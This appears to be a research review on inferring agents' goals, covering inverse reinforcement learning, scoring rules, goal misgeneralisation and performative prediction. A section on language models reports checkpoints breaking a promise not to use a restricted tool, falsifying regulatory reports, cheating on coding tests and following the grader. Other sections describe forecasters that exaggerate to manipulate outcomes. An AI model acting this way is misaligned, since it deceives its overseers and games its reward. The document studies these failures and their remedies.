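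This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell restrict how the doctor can be irrational. They also assume the observer knows how likely a heart attack is given the evidence. As with the umbrella agents, a mistaken belief about the risk could look like a different threshold.

Watching decisions in this way reveals a trade-off the doctor already makes. Developers could also include many borderline cases in an agent's training. The reward would then penalise any agent with the wrong threshold, so training would shape the agent's behaviour as well as measure it. But agents with different goals could still learn the same threshold.

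### Several environments or discount factors

In a sequence of decisions, an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how completely one policy confuses the two. They consider agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal and gives the states those values:

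R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Three states with two actions each have six unknown rewards. The policy gives only one independent probability per state, three in total, so three degrees of freedom remain.

A second discount factor can separate immediate rewards from later ones. In the dock, hall and kitchen example, a Boltzmann-rational robot with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 leaves the dock for the hall 71% of the time under both the original and the shaped reward. If the values in the reward table stay the same but γ changes to 0.5, the robot leaves 92% of the time under the original reward and 97% under the shaped one, because the potentials no longer cancel.

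Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents that have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. If the two problems differ enough, either the policies together determine a shared reward up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both. The exact condition is that a certain set of linear equations has only trivial solutions, which usually holds when actions have sufficiently varied effects. When it only barely holds, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further results of this kind for two or three agents.

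An observer may also be able to choose the environments. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer can choose any environment, a small number of them is enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. The scale of the reward and any constant added to it stay unknown, because they don't affect the agent's choices. If only some environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

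All these theorems assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment and pursues it well. That may be reasonable for a person driving on different kinds of road. But a network trained in mazes with red exits might walk into walls when the exits are blue, and then there may be no sensible reward to recover.

Testing a finished agent in several environments can at most reveal a goal it already has, whereas training in several environments changes which agents earn full reward. If some training mazes had blue exits and red distractions, an agent that sought red things would score badly in them, and training would alter it. Training still could not distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions in all the training mazes.

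### Watching an agent learn

An agent that is still learning tries inferior options, and these early mistakes might show how much it values each option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea mathematically. One of its examples is a film service whose user is still finding out which genres they like.

Suppose first that the learner is only guaranteed to have no regret, meaning that its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. An observer can find the best action by predicting that the learner will repeat its last one. No method can guarantee more, because a learner might choose the same action every time, which is consistent with liking only that action and with liking all of them equally.

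The observer's estimates improve if the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational choices. Suppose a viewer ends up choosing thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 20%. If β is 1 and the values sum to zero, the logarithms of these shares imply values of 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. If the viewer learns fast enough and keeps choosing every genre now and then, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. In problems with several states, the same method recovers each action's long-run value, not its immediate reward, so the observer still can't rule out potential shaping. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for other measures of error.

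The viewer's lasting inconsistency therefore reveals the preferences, and the learning itself adds no guarantee. The model also assumes that the learner is discovering an existing, fixed reward. For a network in training, that reward is the one developers wrote, not the goal the network acquires.

### Paying for honest reports

Economists often ask people how much they value something and pay them in a way that makes an honest answer their best choice. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a method that experimenters still use. To find out how much a mug is worth to someone, the experimenter asks for the most they would pay and then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys the mug at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

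Let v be the person's true value and b the amount they state, and suppose the price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The expected gain is

(vb − b²/2) / 10 = v²/20 − (v − b)²/20.

Only the last term depends on b, and it is zero only when b = v. If the mug is worth 6 to the person, saying 6 gives an expected gain of 1.8, while saying 4 or 8 gives 1.6. The calculation closely resembles the one that derived the Brier score from random umbrella prices. This way of eliciting a value is therefore strictly proper, and it identifies the value as sharply as log loss identifies a probability.

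The method works because the person already wants the mug and the money, and it reveals those preferences without creating them. It also assumes that the answer affects nothing else the person cares about. An AI system that expected developers to retrain it after an unwelcome answer might have a reason to lie, and the incentive for honesty would have to outweigh that reason. Using the same formula as a training reward would not solve the problem, because developers would have to supply v themselves and would be training the system to state a number they had chosen.

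Choices between lotteries can reveal more than a single price, because they show how strongly someone prefers one result to another. Laidlaw and Russell describe the doctor's decisions under uncertainty as a naturally occurring series of such choices. But the theorem on lotteries by Skalse and colleagues shows that even complete preferences between lotteries leave the scale of the reward and some potential shaping undetermined.

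### Recovering a forecaster's loss

A perfect predictor's behaviour also fits more than one objective. Reporting the true probabilities optimises every strictly proper score, so no number of reports would show whether the predictor was trained with log loss or the Brier score. This doesn't matter to anyone who only wants the probabilities. An imperfect predictor's errors may help show which score was used, because the two scores penalise errors differently.

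A forecaster who must give a single value instead of a distribution reveals more about their loss function. The best single forecast is the mean for someone who minimises squared error and the median for someone who minimises absolute error. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, asked when an observer who knows the underlying probabilities can infer the loss function from such forecasts.

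When there are only two possible outcomes, an observer can use the forecasts to locate the probability at which the forecaster switches from one prediction to the other. A forecaster who loses 3 by wrongly predicting rain and 7 by wrongly predicting a dry day predicts rain whenever its probability is at least 0.3. To find this threshold exactly, the observer needs to see forecasts at probabilities arbitrarily close to it on both sides. As with the umbrella, the threshold gives only the ratio of the two losses.

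With three outcomes, different losses can produce identical forecasts. Suppose storms come in categories 1, 2 and 3. One forecaster loses 1 point for confusing categories 1 and 2, 2 points for confusing 2 and 3, and 3 points for confusing 1 and 3. Another loses 3, 1 and 4 points for the same errors. Both do best by naming the median category, so they make the same forecasts whenever they have the same beliefs, although they disagree about how serious each mistake is.

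Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that, apart from a very small set of exceptions, two continuous loss functions that always favour a correct forecast produce the same forecasts only if one is, in effect, a rescaled version of the other. But recovering an arbitrary loss function may require observing forecasts in an enormous variety of situations. For example, if every distribution is symmetric, the mean equals the median, so a forecaster who minimises squared error makes the same forecasts as one who minimises absolute error. Sometimes the range of possible outcomes has to vary as well as their probabilities.

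An observer can partly infer a forecaster's goals even if the forecaster has private information. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and the forecaster predicts rain on 50% of days. The average chance of rain on the days with a rain forecast is then at most 20%, so the forecaster's threshold for predicting rain is at most 0.2. The forecaster must therefore consider unexpected rain at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

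## Experiments on the goals that reward training produces

The theorems on inferring rewards describe which goals are consistent with an agent's behaviour, but not which of those goals training will produce. To find out, researchers train an agent in situations where two goals would lead to the same actions, then test it in situations where they would lead to different ones. Early experiments used simple video games, and some recent ones use large language models.

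### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

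Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agents were rewarded for getting the coin in every training level. But going right had always earned as much reward as going to the coin, so the reward did not favour one over the other.

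Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the tests, and a larger share helped more. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the moved coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests that the coin influenced them somewhat.

In a second experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese. So an agent can learn the wrong goal even when pursuing the right one would earn more reward.

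In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this choice was a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines.

The last game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. They acted as if keys were valuable in themselves and not just a means of opening chests.

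### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

One might object that "the agent's goal is to go right" just means that the agent goes right. Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule d with no purpose. Averaging over the possible rewards and the possible rules gives

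p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d),

where each η is a prior. They define goal misgeneralisation as a case where the agent gets a low reward in the test, but its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation. The result depends on the priors. Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities only in a small gridworld, a maze made of square cells.

Even if an agent has a goal, several descriptions of that goal may fit its behavior. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests supported the simpler description that they moved right. The agents' networks also had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training, and these had learned different proxies. Only the critic had learned to value a location, so the goal one would attribute to the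 network depended on which part one examined.

An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a "behavioural selection model" of AI motivations. In this model, a motivation is a description used to predict an AI's outputs, with no claim about the mechanisms inside it. Even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" can count as a motivation.

The CoinRun result still matters on this view, because "it goes right" predicted what the agents did in new levels and "it wants coins" did not. But the ambiguity about goals then becomes an ambiguity about behaviour outside the training data. Predictors have that problem too, as shown by the image classifiers that disagreed about altered pictures. The CoinRun agents differ in that they stayed competent while doing the wrong thing.

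### When the goals rarely differ

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare the levels that distinguish two goals can be before training fails to separate the goals. They scaled rewards so that an agent's total is between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible total by more than some amount C. In all other levels, any behavior that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one.

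Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, this policy could pursue the wrong goal perfectly in deployment and fall short of the best average reward there by more than βC.

A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.8, this policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in deployment.

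Training to an exact optimum would avoid this problem, as it would avoid a predictor's mistakes in rare contexts, but real training stops short of that. The theorem shows that training could find a misgeneralising policy, but not that this is likely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent on the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best reward possible there. An adversary, another part of the training program, chooses these levels. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore keep choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

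They prove in their second theorem that if the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on average over any mixture of those levels in deployment. Choosing levels for their low reward would not work as well, because the adversary could pick mazes in which no mouse could reach the cheese.

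In gridworld experiments, agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels learned the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal were too rare. Agents trained with regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced of these methods failed less often. But these methods didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes, and some agents still learned the wrong goal.

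With this approach, developers don't have to guess in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, as they would to know that they should move the coin. But the adversary has to be able to produce levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one, and the reward has to be correct in those levels. If every available maze has its cheese in the corner, the guarantee doesn't cover mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

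### Simple policies come first

When several policies earn nearly the same reward, training may favour the simplest. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of the preference for simplicity.

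They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ. Many settings of a network's parameters perform almost as well as a given solution. If we halve the extra regret we allow, the volume of this set shrinks by a factor of roughly 2 to the power λ. A small λ means the network's parameters don't have to be set very precisely to implement the policy.

Their theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters. After n episodes, this probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by exp(−nG), where G is the estimated regret. (They also allow a constant that adjusts how strongly regret counts, which is 1 here.) With enough episodes, the learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of approximately

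nG + λ ln n.

Suppose going to the corner has a regret of 0.01 and a λ of 10, while going to the cheese has no regret and a λ of 20. The learner favours the corner until about 9,100 episodes, then switches to the cheese. If the cheese is so rarely away from the corner that going to the corner has a regret of only 0.001, the learner switches at about 117,000 episodes.

If the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese both have zero regret, and the switch to the cheese policy never happens. More data instead strengthens the preference for the corner, by a factor that grows roughly as n¹⁰. Unlimited data can therefore select one of several policies with equal reward, but the selection is based on simplicity, which need not match what the developers wanted. Predictors should have a similar bias, because this theory extends earlier work on supervised learning.

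Elliott and colleagues tested the theory by training a mouse in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the mouse moved up and left with equal probability. Then it reliably went to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change in behavior, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicted.

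An agent from the middle stage would have resembled the corner-seeking mouse of the 2022 experiment. With more training, this agent learned the intended behaviour, because the reward distinguished that behaviour from going to the corner. The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages, but only in a small gridworld. Real training also adjusts one network in small steps instead of tracking probabilities for all possible networks. Finally, the measured λ is a property of a policy in a particular network, so a goal that is easy to state in English may still be complex by this measure.

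### The order of training

The goals an agent learned earlier can also affect what it learns from a new reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

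The training had never rewarded these agents for choosing between two possible goals, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices, in which the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses each object. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the agents had consistent preferences, though it does not show that their networks stored anything like a table of scores.

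Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of image-processing network. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and it valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

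Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which training changes a few numbers, such as the values of colours and shapes, in whatever direction increases the reward. In a simplified version, an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and training raises the two equally until they sum to 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the sum starts at 2, so cross rises to 3 and black to only 1.

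In the opposite order, black ends with a value of 2 and red with 1. Both agents have trained on the same two objects and would go to either one, but given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the first agent chooses red and the second chooses black. Neither stage gave the agents a reason to unlearn their first preference.

The full model predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence that Brown and Young had not used to fit it. But all the agents were small networks trained only in mazes, so these results don't show which features would matter most for a language model.

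Language models, too, usually undergo reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how this starting point affects what reinforcement learning amplifies. One effect is that successful strategies the model already uses more often get reinforced more. Suppose a model uses one successful strategy 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.4.

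A basic reinforcement learning update changes a strategy's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, in proportion to

probability of the strategy × (its reward − the average reward).

This is 0.18 for the first strategy and 0.06 for the second, so the first strategy's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. A KL penalty would preserve their original 3-to-1 ratio at the optimum, but the reward alone does not restore it.

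### Language models that follow the grader

A language model may learn enough about its training to form beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. It could then get a high reward by doing what its developers intend or by doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two policies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

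Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is unreliable, because the model may infer that it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that presented false claims about what the grader and users prefer as facts. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy used list comprehensions minus how often the second did.

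The comparison is needed because a single copy's behaviour would be ambiguous. If it started to write more list comprehensions, it might be trying to satisfy the grader, it might have inferred that users also wanted them, or the documents might just have made list comprehensions more prominent. The table shows what three imaginary models would do.

| What determines the model's choice | List comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | List comprehensions if users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
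|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| The users' preference | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Habit | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions (checkpoints) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap in coding style tended to rise over the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

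The experiments also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

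To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the favoured party each time. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

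These experiments address the objection about goals more directly than the maze experiments do. Højmark and colleagues changed a belief the model had about the grader and measured the effect on its behaviour, so their results are evidence that such beliefs help cause what the model does. *Reward is not the optimization target* had left open whether rewarding a system would make it want reward. In this run, reinforcement learning did make the model more inclined to pursue reward.

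The method cannot show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other aim. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also treats reward-seeking as something that can vary with context, so a model might follow the grader when coding but not in ordinary conversation. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

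Future models might also learn to discount invented documents. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader asked whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use such measurements in training, so nothing has led models to discount the documents.

### Why more variety may not help

Placing the coins randomly made running right a worse strategy than going to the coin. More varied training does not penalise reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that correctly infers what the grader rewards can earn full reward in every environment. Correcting the grader's mistakes would not help either, because such a model would follow the corrected grader.

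Training in more varied environments might even favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, explores this with a mathematical toy model. Suppose developers divide 1,000 training updates equally among 10 environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment can benefit from 100 updates, or from only two if there are 500 environments. A strategy that works everywhere could benefit from all 1,000 in either case. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. But a reader points out in a comment on the essay that this depends on whether updates in one environment strengthen the same strategy in others.

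A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's share is the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, whether or not they are polite. If half of a model's answers are polite, and 60% of the polite answers but only 40% of the others are correct, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. Selecting answers in proportion to their reward would then raise the polite share from 50% to 60%.

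In a small simulation trained with GRPO, traits became more common if they correlated positively with success and rarer if they correlated negatively, and the changes closely matched the Price equation. A trait could not spread if no available action displayed it, however useful it would have been. So the goals that reinforcement learning strengthens depend on what the model already does as well as on the reward.

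Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It is meant to provide numbers for comparing and testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument, from *Physics of RL*, is that variety favours reward-seeking. The rise in o3's grader gap doesn't test this argument, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run. A direct test would compare runs that used the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments.

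## When a prediction changes the outcome it is scored on

The proof that a strictly proper scoring rule has one best report relies on the true distribution staying the same whatever the report is. This holds for text that people wrote years ago. But people act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. If an AI system predicts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and cause the fall. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

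Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated in 1956 the necessary assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Without this assumption, the true probability depends on the report. In this section, p is the reported probability and f(p) is the true probability once p is public. An honest report has to be self-consistent, meaning that p = f(p).

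### A false report with a better score

Suppose a ticket seller publishes the probability that a concert will sell out. A high number makes people hurry to buy, so publishing p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent report is 0.6. The expected half Brier loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

where the first term measures how inaccurate the report is and the second how unpredictable the outcome is.

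| Report | True probability after publication | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best report is 1, meaning that the concert is certain to sell out. This report is false, and making it raises the chance of a sell-out from 60% to 80%.

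In the original proof, the report could not affect how unpredictable the outcome was, so only accuracy mattered. Here, raising the report from 0.6 to 0.62 increases inaccuracy by only 0.0001 but reduces unpredictability by 0.0021. For small exaggerations, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from reduced unpredictability is proportional to the exaggeration.

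Log loss creates a weaker version of the same incentive. The best report is about 0.82, which makes the true probability 0.71 and gives an expected loss of 0.638, compared with 0.673 for the honest report. Claiming certainty would be a mistake under log loss, because the loss would be infinite if the concert failed to sell out.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case where that probability is the only self-consistent report but another report has a better expected score.

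Their proof starts with the case f(p) = p, where the event's probability always equals the reported one. Every report is then self-consistent, but some score better than others because they make the outcome more predictable. They then pull f very slightly towards the chosen probability, which leaves only one self-consistent report but hardly changes the scores. For example, if f(p) = 0.99p + 0.006, the only self-consistent report is 0.6, which has an expected half Brier loss of 0.24, while a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.004.

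These cases are typical. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability 1 no self-consistent report strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest expected score. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a self-consistent report of exactly 0.5 under the Brier score, where a small change in the probability hardly affects how predictable the outcome is.

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.5 for the concert. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

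p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p) / G″(p),

where G is the convex curve of an honest forecaster's expected score. With two outcomes, the error is therefore at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under log loss. For the concert, these limits are 0.25 and 0.11, and the actual errors are 0.20 and 0.11. With weaker influence, such as f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the best report under the Brier score is 0.633 and the true probability is 0.607.

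With two outcomes, choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere keeps the error small. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, so by the formula the error is at most L/K. Setting K to 50 would lead the ticket seller to report 0.62 when the truth is 0.61. But G″ also determines how strongly the rule penalises mistakes, and with this K it is about 4,000 times larger at 2/3 than at 1/2. A system trained with this rule might predict much worse near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

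With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given L. Reports about three outcomes fill a triangle, rather than a line as with two, so a forecaster can move a report along a contour where honest reports all score the same, and f may make the outcome more predictable at the new report. No proper rule can penalize every such move enough to deter it. The minimum error in the proof is only about 0.013L when L is small, so the theorem excludes a perfect rule but doesn't show that errors must be large.

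In simulations of 948 random linear versions of f, with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10. That is equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulations show that substantial errors can occur without a specially designed f, but they don't measure how much real forecasts influence outcomes.

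### Training only on the past

The simplest remedy is to train on outcomes that the predictor could not have affected. Ordinary next-token training on old text does this, and the uniqueness proof applies to it unchanged. But text written before a model existed contains no reactions to that model's answers. The training data therefore doesn't cover cases where the model's answers affect the outcome, so the objective does not determine what the model will do in those cases.

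*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a system could still come to exploit its influence. From historical data, it might learn to choose whichever prediction it expects to score best, and still do so when it knows that people will react. It might also have learned to search through possible predictions. Selection outside the training algorithm could also favour systems that exploit their influence. If a company repeatedly keeps the forecasting system with the best record on published forecasts, a system that always predicts a sell-out will beat an honest one by 0.20 to 0.24, even if no system was trained on the effects of its forecasts.

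### Objectives that lead to self-consistent predictions

A predictor can also learn from outcomes it did affect, as long as each update treats those outcomes as fixed. Suppose the ticket seller starts with a report of 1 and sees 80% of such concerts sell out. Retraining on these results gives a report of 0.8. The next rounds give 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625, and the reports approach 0.6. In each round, the predictor adopts the report that would have scored best on the outcomes that occurred, and under a strictly proper score there is only one such report.

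Ordinary gradient descent on the observed outcomes does the same in smaller steps. It calculates how the loss would change if the report changed but the outcome didn't. This is called a stop-gradient because it leaves out the report's effect on the outcome. A reinforcement learning method that tries different reports and reinforces those with the best scores would include that effect and end at 1. Both methods have the same optimum when reports don't affect outcomes, but here the training algorithm determines whether the system learns to report the truth.

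Repeated retraining converges to the only self-consistent report if L is below 1. With stronger influence (L of 1 or more), it may not converge. For example, if publishing p made the true probability 1 − p, full retraining that started at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 and never reach the self-consistent report of 0.5.

Boeken and colleagues instead change the score, so that it estimates only the inaccuracy. Suppose the ticket seller publishes the same report for two similar concerts whose results are independent. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a sell-out and 0 otherwise. The product

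(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an average of (p − f(p))², with no term for unpredictability. Its lowest average is zero, which only self-consistent reports achieve. One concert would not be enough. The expected score from a single outcome is a straight line in the true probability, and a line that is zero when the report is accurate must either be zero everywhere or fall below zero on one side. This remedy therefore needs repeated outcomes, which many important forecasts do not have.

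### Separate forecasts for each response

Sometimes no report is self-consistent. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the authorities impose social distancing during an epidemic if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, so a forecast above 50% makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for each response: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. These conditional forecasts are correct whatever the authorities do. They are the only correct ones if publishing them affects the outbreak only through the authorities' decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outbreak.

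Scoring conditional forecasts is harder, because we observe only the outcome of the action someone took. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B succeeds 25% of the time. If the predictor is honest, the user chooses A, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.693. If it claims A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. The predictor is never penalized for the lie, because nobody tries plan A.

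One remedy is to reward the predictor partly according to the user's utility, so that it gets a lower reward if it steers the user to a worse plan. But someone must then specify that utility, which using a predictor was supposed to make unnecessary.

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If both predictors lie about plan A, the user chooses B and both get zero. If one of them switches to the truth, and the user judges each plan by the more favourable forecast, the user chooses A. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.693 and the liar 0.916, so telling the truth earns it 0.223 on average. Steering the user towards a predictable plan earns nothing, because it improves both scores equally.

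Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and all predictors are honest about it, though they may be somewhat wrong about the other actions. A stricter version, in which the user chooses an action on which the predictors disagree, makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. But even slight noise in the forecasts would then lead the user to take actions just because the noise made the predictors disagree. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can give the first guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get that guarantee by accident.

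Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training accounted for each prediction's effect on the user's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but its average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's utility levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising.

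In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the predictions' effects.

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. They also require the list of actions to be detailed enough. For example, if a user asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about meals, a predictor could still influence the choice of meal.

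### Deployed predictions as interventions

Bengio and colleagues separate predicting the effects of an answer from choosing which answer to publish. Their 2026 design treats each published answer as an intervention, an outside action whose effects the predictor can forecast. The predictor should assign a sell-out a probability of 0.8 if the ticket seller publishes 1, and 0.6 if the seller publishes 0.6. Given the prior and the dataset, each of these probabilities has one correct posterior value, so the training objective still has a unique optimum.

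Training is consequence-invariant, so the effects of publishing an answer never become a training signal in the same run. Developers may still record those effects as ordinary observations for a later run.

A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that the predictor would still output given that q will be published. For the concert, this is 0.6. If there is no such number, the scaffold can publish the q that differs least from the predictor's output given that q.

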